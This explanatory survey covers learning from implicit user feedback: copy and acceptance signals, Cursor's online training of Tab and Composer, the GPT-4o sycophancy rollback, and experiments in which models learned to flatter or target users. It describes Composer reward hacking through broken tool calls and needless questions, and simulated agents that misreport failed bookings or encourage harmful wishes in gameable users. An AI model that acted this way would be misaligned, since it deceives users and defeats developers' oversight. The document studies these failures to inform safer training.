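The user does not copy the answer in 82% of cases, and likes it anyway in 42%. In general,

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{r(1-t)}{1-rt} = \frac{0.42}{0.82} \approx 0.51$$

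If a user doesn't copy an answer of this kind, it is still slightly more likely than not that the answer pleased them. If people copied 90% of the answers they liked, that probability would fall to 13%, so silence is much stronger evidence that a user disliked an answer when people usually copy the ones they like.

Two neural networks estimate $r$ and $t$ from the question and answer. The method calculates the group probabilities from these estimates, trains the networks on those probabilities as fractional labels, and repeats both steps. The uncopied answer in the table gets a label of 0.51 for liking instead of 0. Yahoo's researchers alternated between similar steps to fit their dwell-time curves.

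Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but copying data alone cannot show whether they are. An answer with $r = 0.3$ and $t = 0.6$ would also get copied 18% of the time, but if the user did not copy it, the chance that they liked it would be only 15%. The formulas treat $r$ and $t$ symmetrically, so the two networks would fit the copying data equally well if they were swapped. A developer could find out which way round is right by asking a few users who did not copy an answer whether they liked it.

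In the model, users also never copy an answer they dislike. But people may copy an answer to check it elsewhere, or to show a colleague how bad it is. If 5% of the users in the table who disliked the answer copied it, a tenth of the copies would be false positives. Wang and colleagues leave noisy feedback such as misclicks to future work.

Their tests could not expose this problem because they simulated the copying. They took three datasets of answers with existing ratings, treated the well-rated answers as liked, and randomly chose which of the users who liked an answer would copy it. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method explained.

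| Dataset | Uncopied counted as disliked | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Counting every uncopied answer as disliked was clearly a mistake, though several older methods already recovered most of the loss this caused. On the third dataset, "liking" was a rating of how severe the answer's harm was, but real users who ask for something harmful may well copy the harmful answer.

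### Polite thanks for failed tasks

A reward model that misreads some reactions may still be useful if developers train on its scores once and check the result. But the errors could build up if a model keeps learning from its users with nobody checking. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In each, a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted.

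Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Kongsilp scored each model out of 100 on 50 separate shopping tasks. The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days:

| Judge | Evidence it used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
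| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| None (no training) | – | 14 |

Both kinds of self-judging model improved quickly in the first week and then declined. In a separate year-long run, five models that judged themselves while hearing the user ended with an average score of 5, while the one trained on true outcomes scored 61. The comparison is slightly confounded because the models differed in training as well as in judge. All except those trained on true outcomes could retry a failed task and learn from the difference.

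The models mostly learned to complete a purchase, not to choose better products. Before training, they bought something on 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something on 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. Any model whose score collapsed had stopped making purchases.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a small language model that received the request and the user's reaction but not the purchase. It did not train during a life, so the shopping model could not influence how the judge scored it. The judge could give a reaction 100, 80, 20 or 0, or call it unclear, in which case the shopping model learned nothing from it. Kongsilp made three versions:

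- The first learned mainly from 39,775 of the WildChat reactions that Peng and colleagues had labelled.
- The second learned from a larger language model's labels for reactions in six datasets, along with invented examples of sarcasm, polite dissatisfaction and other hard cases.
- The third first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is.

| Reaction | First version | Second version | Third version |
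|---|---|---|---|
| The product is exactly right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Warm thanks for trying, then leaves | 100 | Often approval | Unclear |
| It will do, I suppose | 100 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Next request, no comment | 80 or unclear | Mostly unclear | Unclear |

The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to each outcome. Kongsilp tested the second version with users who sometimes gave up politely, settled for less or moved on without comment. One user asked for men's loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the judge scored this reaction 100.

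Three of the five models trained with the second version learned from between one and three such failures on the first night. Their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered. The other two models reached 55 and 57.

This can happen even if a judge misreads only a few reactions. Before training, the model bought nothing on about 80% of tasks, so around 24 of the first day's 30 users would have got nothing. In the simulation, about half of these users gave up. The second version mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, which implies about two false lessons on the first night, and real successes were too rare at that stage to outweigh them.

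The third version cut this error rate to 1.0%, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second version. The test was not independent, because Kongsilp's labelling guide for the third version included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell. After 14 days, four of the five models trained with the third version scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single conversation in which the customer politely gave up.

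The four remaining models then declined too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for the models with the true outcome. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp had not tested a model with equally few lessons chosen by true outcome.

The simulated users were probably more polite than real ones. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations and polite in 5.6%. But clear praise is also much rarer in real conversations. Kongsilp's users praised 40% of perfect purchases, while only 1% of WildChat follow-ups were positive. The risk depends on the share of thank-yous that follow failures, which neither figure measures.

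### Users who cannot check the result

The WebShop users knew whether they had got the right product. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. The customer sees only the conversation, not the database where the agent changes a booking or an order. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to do it, but the customer thanked the agent and said that was all they needed.

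The third version of the judge correctly classified these thanks as approval. But 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed, so the agents learned mostly from failures that the customer had thanked them for. Over 30 days, the larger of two models went from completing 23% of the test tasks to completing 4%.

Some of that fall had another cause, since the same model also fell to 13% when it trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. This may be because three quarters of those conversations were about airline bookings and the model got worse at everything else. With three lives for each judge, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The clearest difference was on the airline tasks, where the models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and those that learned from thanks ended at 2%. The smaller model did slightly better with thanks (15%) than with true outcomes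 (13%).

Other tests have found the same gap between satisfaction and success. *GAUGE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent told a customer it had changed all their T-shirt orders when it had missed one. A human panel rated the customer's satisfaction at 5.5 out of 7. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users judged 56% of the failed tasks they examined to be done when the agent reported back. After they checked the state of the website, the figure was 27%.

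Kongsilp pooled 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives and found a correlation of −0.81 between the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons and the model's final score. The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures to learn from. It also comes mostly from differences between judges. Among models that judged themselves, the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score.

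The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 that used one of the three separate judges, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the remaining 13, one never learned anything and scored 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or above. Learning from failed attempts early on appears to have done lasting damage, at least in models this small.

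### Learning from the wording of a complaint

A score reduces a complaint to a single number and throws away the explanation of what went wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the wording directly, without a reward model. They give the language model the user's follow-up message as a hint, then compare how likely each word of its original answer is with and without the hint. For word $y_i$, the training signal is

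$$A_i = \ln\frac{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, follow-up, earlier words})}{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, earlier words})}$$

Training makes tokens (words or parts of words) with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns from its own behaviour with the benefit of hindsight.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only a yes or no. The model says yes, then adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose the first extra word had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.05 after it. Then $A_i$ is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, so the model learns to stop sooner. The word "yes" keeps its high probability, whereas a low score for the whole answer would have counted against that word too.

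Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. All five test scores rose, by between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points. With randomly chosen conversations, three scores rose by at most 1.4 points and two fell slightly. In the examples the team examined, unrelated follow-ups had almost no effect, even without a separate classifier to filter them out.

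A user who politely gives up would be a harder case, because they don't correct the model and it would have to infer from the context that it had failed. A user's protest against a correct refusal could also make the model more willing to comply next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

Liu and colleagues had earlier found such feedback too noisy to help reliably. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without access to the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. These are the results with WildChat data:

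| Benchmark and model | Rewritten without the complaint | Rewritten using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, where the questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that people state their wishes more fully in WildBench questions, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

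Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the automatic scoring. They planted errors in good answers, so they knew what needed fixing, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. With complaints from real conversations, the share rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

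They then took the real cases where only the version written with feedback had resolved the complaint, and had another language model compare the two versions. It preferred the one that resolved the complaint 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Such judges tended to reward changes in style and miss the correction.

This makes the earlier negative result less convincing, since Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic scoring, but does not overturn it. The test on real conversations counts an answer as better if it addresses the complaint, which favours answers written with the complaint in view. Human checks in that test also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts. The test with planted errors provides stronger evidence, but its feedback was always accurate, and the researchers did not train any model on the results.

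Even an accurate complaint may apply to only one person. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first answer was not a mistake, and other people who ask for pasta may want cheese. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question.

The rest could still help a chatbot adapt to the person who made them. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users who were assigned tastes, such as a liking for short, casual replies. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. The simulated users always reacted according to their tastes, so the experiment does not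 show how the model would respond to someone who wants short replies only because they are in a hurry that day.

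## Accepted and kept code as a training reward

A chatbot's developer usually cannot see what happens to an answer after someone copies it. But a code editor can track a suggestion after the programmer accepts it, because the code stays in a file the programmer is still editing. Companies that make coding assistants now train on whether programmers accept the code and whether they keep it.

### From the Tab key to a training label

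A code-completion tool shows its suggestion in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses the programmer's response directly as a training reward, without a separate reward model. The editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as not accepted if they make any other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab.

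The rule gives these labels in some invented cases:

| What the programmer does | Label |
|---|---|
| Reads the suggestion, likes it and presses Tab | Accepted |
| Presses Tab to indent a line just as a suggestion appears | Accepted |
| Presses Tab to see the code in colour, then deletes it | Accepted |
| Is still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds | Not accepted |
| Answers the phone | Not accepted |
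| Likes the idea but types it out by hand | Not accepted |

Only the first label is clearly right. RLinf's published results do not show how much the other labels matter, because a language model, rather than users, scored the completions. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 on a scale of 0 to 10.

Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX renamed Grok Build in December 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, has trained on real key presses. Its completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

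$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless $p$ is above 25%. The version that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

However, the threshold applies to how often programmers press the accept key, which can differ from how often they want the code. Suppose they would keep a certain kind of suggestion 10% of the time, but accept it another 20% of the time just to look at it. The acceptance rate is 30%, so showing the suggestion gives an average reward of 0.05. If only kept code counted as accepted, the average reward would be -0.15.

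### Accepting first and checking later

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to complete a task with GitHub Copilot, then watch a recording and label what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall. Sometimes they put off checking a suggestion, either to see it with syntax highlighting after accepting it or because Copilot was offering a longer piece of code one line at a time. They accepted 98% of these suggestions. They later edited 53% of the ones they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

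Rejections also depended on what the programmer was doing. People accepted 80% of suggestions while they were checking them, but only 7% while they were writing new code. Part of this gap must come from people stopping to check the suggestions that looked promising. But many of the rejections probably came from programmers who were busy with something else. RLinf's rule would count them all against the suggestions.

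Acceptance may also partly reflect habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. This doesn't prove habit, since some developers may get better suggestions because their work is more routine. Still, a model trained on raw acceptances would learn partly from which developer received the suggestion.

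*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that compared acceptance with how quickly people worked. Its 243 participants did short coding tasks with help from one of several models or none. They accepted 15% of completions from GPT-3.5, 9% from the smaller of two CodeLlama models and 5% from the larger one. People without help took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the larger CodeLlama model were about 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller one were about 10 seconds slower. Accepted code from the larger model was also more likely to remain after a minute. However, neither the 64-second saving nor the gap between 5% and 9% was statistically significant, and the times include people who used a chat window instead of completions. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for preferring persistence to acceptance.

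*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) traced 53,600 edits that 1,141 developers made during ordinary work. Developers abandoned 31% of accepted completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Most of the rest stayed nearly intact. The dataset includes only completions with traceable later edits, so the abandoned share may differ for accepted code in general.

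### What it means to keep code

Keeping a suggestion is better evidence of what a programmer wants than accepting it, because the programmer has had time to change their mind. Someone who hits Tab by mistake will usually undo it within seconds, and someone who accepts a suggestion just to look at it will delete it if it is wrong. Mozannar and Bansal's team recommended counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes.

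GitHub has made a similar change. *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters programmers keep. Counting characters could instead favour long suggestions, since programmers may leave a long but harmless comment in the file. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning did produce overlong completions padded with comments, and the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

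Programmers also keep code they don't like. They may sensibly leave a clumsy function alone if it will waste five minutes next month but would take twenty to rewrite. They may also keep code because they never looked at it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on request. The developers committed, or saved to the project's history, 59.4% of the code the agents wrote.

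| | Agent wrote part of the committed code | Agent wrote over 99% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent's code that developers committed | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| New vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher retention could mean better code or less scrutiny. Vulnerability counts from an automatic scanner suggest less scrutiny, although developers may also choose different kinds of work to hand entirely to the agent. Rewarding code for being kept would have favoured the sessions with three times as many vulnerabilities per line.

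The opposite error is to treat every deletion or change as a rejection. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tracked code in 215 open-source projects after it was adopted. Of the later changes to code from AI agents, about 36% were bug fixes and 38% were improvements or new features. A developer who extends a function may have been happy with the original code.

Even the choice of what to count can reverse the result. Rahman and colleagues imagine a project with 100 contributions, one of 10,000 lines and 99 of ten lines each. If someone reformats the large one, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the contributions have. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers ran 88 versions of their analysis. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed code from the autonomous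 agent Devin sooner than human code, but only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

### New versions every five hours

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on what users do with its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle in which the company releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, the company releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current model's own behaviour and makes training less likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

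Rewarding a model for code that users accept and keep supplements more conventional training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions. A simulation can reproduce the user's computer quite well but cannot reproduce the user, and this is the main reason to learn from live use.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a randomised test on users. With the improved version, the measure of edits that stay in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The follow-up messages have the weaknesses of chatbot feedback, but they can reveal some bad code that the user keeps. The improvement in both measures is encouraging, though Cursor gives no baselines or margins of error, and faster responses could explain some of the drop in complaints. Both measures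 also resemble the signals Composer was trained on, so the test is better evidence that training improved those signals than that it improved the code.

### Failed tasks that disappeared from the data

Models trained with reinforcement learning often reward hack, which means they raise the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

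Suppose that success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt with a success rate of $p$ then earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average:

| Task | Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, dropped | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Easy | 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

In the simplest form of this training, dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, since neither changes the model. When honest attempts at the hard task succeed less than 50% of the time, as they do here, training makes them less likely, and broken calls become more likely by default.

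Dropping the data also makes the results look better. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and the model earns an average reward of 0.1 when it makes a real attempt at every task. If it breaks its calls on every hard task, only the easy ones remain in the data, and the average rises to 0.6 even though half the users get nothing.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. A model that breaks every hard call then gets an average reward of −0.2, and an honest attempt is better than a broken call as long as it has any chance of success. The Tab model also gets zero for doing nothing, but deliberately, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can carry on typing, whereas someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug needs it to try.

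Discarding data for other reasons can cause similar problems. Some researchers drop attempts that exceed a length limit, since the model could not finish them. Cursor's report on Composer 2 mentions earlier work in which this made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if a model can avoid the penalty for a bad answer by exceeding the limit. In small trials, Cursor found no benefit from dropping these attempts and kept them.

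### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. With the same invented rewards, an edit with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, and a question earns 0. If the user's answer raises the chance to 45%, the edit still earns −0.1 on average, so asking another question is still the better choice. Jackson and colleagues write that this incentive never reversed, and that without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply.

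The reward should not count every question as a failure, because some requests are ambiguous and the user would rather answer a question than undo a bad edit. In Baumann's data, the agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users objected to its work or interrupted it in about half. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. It changed the reward function to stabilise that rate, but does not describe the new formula. One possibility is to give a question credit if it eventually leads to a good edit and a penalty if the user never gets one.

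The share of edits that users keep can rise without any improvement in the code. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half. Overall, users keep 82%. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the figure rises to 90%, although the agent has done less of the work.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but argue that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model.

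That condition assumes most of the problem is already solved, because a reward that fully captured what users want could not be hacked. Both of Composer's hacks developed while real people were using it. Users who got a broken tool call instead of a repaired program may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so they never affected the reward. Users could also object to needless questions, yet the reward still favoured asking them. Cursor discovered the second hack through a separate measure it happened to be watching, the rate of edits.

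Unlike a simulation, real users can alert developers to cheating, if their objections show up in a measure the developers check. But users can object only to what they notice. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may take far longer to find. If one were found after 30 days, Cursor could have released as many as 144 newer versions by then, each trained partly on data that counted the flawed code as a success.

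Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a complete result. A user can tell more from a finished feature than from a single edit, at least about whether it runs. But they will have several hours' worth of code to read, and may keep it without reading it all.

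## Thumbs-up, flattery and models that influence their users

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether the user meant to judge the answer. But people may approve of an answer because it flatters them, or because they can't see what is wrong with it. A model trained on their ratings can then learn to win approval without giving better answers.

### The GPT-4o update

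On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean pursuing human approval single-mindedly.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

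As an invented example of how such changes can do harm together, suppose the main reward is 0.20 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's total. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.12, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, even though the main reward is still 0.20 higher for the frank one.

Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's offline tests and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings,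 and a model that had learned to collect them would be expected to do well.

OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

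### How much the thumbs-up reward explains

OpenAI was less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about which reward it had added, what its tests had found and what its testers had said. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have together caused it. It believed they had collectively weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI doesn't report the reward weights or any results from retraining the model without the new reward, which would have been the most direct test.

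In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company internally reached a firmer conclusion, that it had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But they also report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. A reward introduced in April cannot explain the flattery in the March version. User ratings may still have contributed to it, since the first statement describes them as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models.

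Return visits also influenced which version OpenAI chose. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, but OpenAI released it.

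Agarwal and colleagues' method for recommenders would treat later visits as a sign of lasting value, but flattery may also bring people back the next day, judging by HH. Heavy use calls for caution too. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more.

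The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Testing for flattery

One way to measure sycophancy is to contradict a model when it is right. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a test in which Mikah Sargent first asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia. When the model answered Canberra, Sargent questioned the answer, suggested Sydney, and then demanded that the model give in. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that enough rounds of such pressure could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, though one of the universities says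 AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

Many questions have no agreed answer for a model to defend. Sargent therefore also described an invented argument between two people from each person's side, to see whether the model would support whoever was asking. If it tells each person that they are right and the other is wrong, at least one verdict must be mistaken, and the researcher can tell this without knowing who was right.

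Both tests could miss a model that flatters only certain people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A model could treat such a group badly with almost no effect on its average score.

### Models that target the users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

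| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice about a risky first step | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To play down the dangers |
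| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking result resembles the case of Kongsilp's simulated customers, who gave thanks for failed work, except that here the model learned to cause the misunderstanding.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users better judgement. Even when harmful answers could win approval from only 2% of users, called "gameable", the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice.

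These invented ratings show why that pays:

| Answer | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.08, so a company that watched the average would hardly notice. If the model is unsure about a user, and $g$ is the probability that the user is gameable, encouragement earns more than sound advice when

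$$9g + 2(1-g) > 5g + 8(1-g), \qquad \text{or} \qquad g > 0.6$$

Starting from 2%, reaching that probability requires a clue about 74 times as common among gameable users as among others. The experiment gave the model strong clues through a profile that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Follow-up experiments removed those descriptions. In one, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

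These experiments used an even mix of the two groups, so with the invented ratings, a clue needs to be only 1.5 times as common among gameable users as among the others for targeting to be worthwhile. The 75% and 20% figures suggest that the model could tell the groups apart only roughly, which might not be enough to make targeting worthwhile if 2% of users were gameable. The evidence for targeting a very small minority is therefore strongest when the model has something like a stored profile to use. Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

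### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

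The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini find harmful answers and remove them from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale that excluded anything above 2. In another version, they used the removed answers as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. This was harder for the filter to detect, and it still let the model avoid admitting that the tool had failed.

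Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't help much either. The reasoning almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user. The researchers caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The simulations can't show how often this would happen in a real product, because in them the booking tool always failed and risky choices led to good experiences, at least in the short term. But in a real product, a few users who reward harmful answers might be enough to cause it, and the experiments are good evidence that high average satisfaction can't rule out serious harm to those users.

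### When the system changes what people want

Someone who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that never happened would presumably withdraw their approval if they learned the truth. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, in which the person stays satisfied because the system has changed what they want.

In their model, $s$ is the state of the outside world and $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action $a$ by the system can change both. The person's evaluation of an action is $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, where $s'$ is the state that follows, so the same event can be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another. A standard model of an AI system's choices would have a single fixed reward function. Here the designer must choose which $\theta$ to use when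 adding up

$$\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which keeps or restores his original outlook. Bob values the two actions as follows:

| Bob's outlook | Leave him alone | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose he starts with his original outlook and the system acts three times. The totals depend on which of Bob's preferences count:

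| Preferences used to judge | Leave him alone each time | Show conspiracies each time |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |
| Those he would have had without the system's influence | 30 | −300 |

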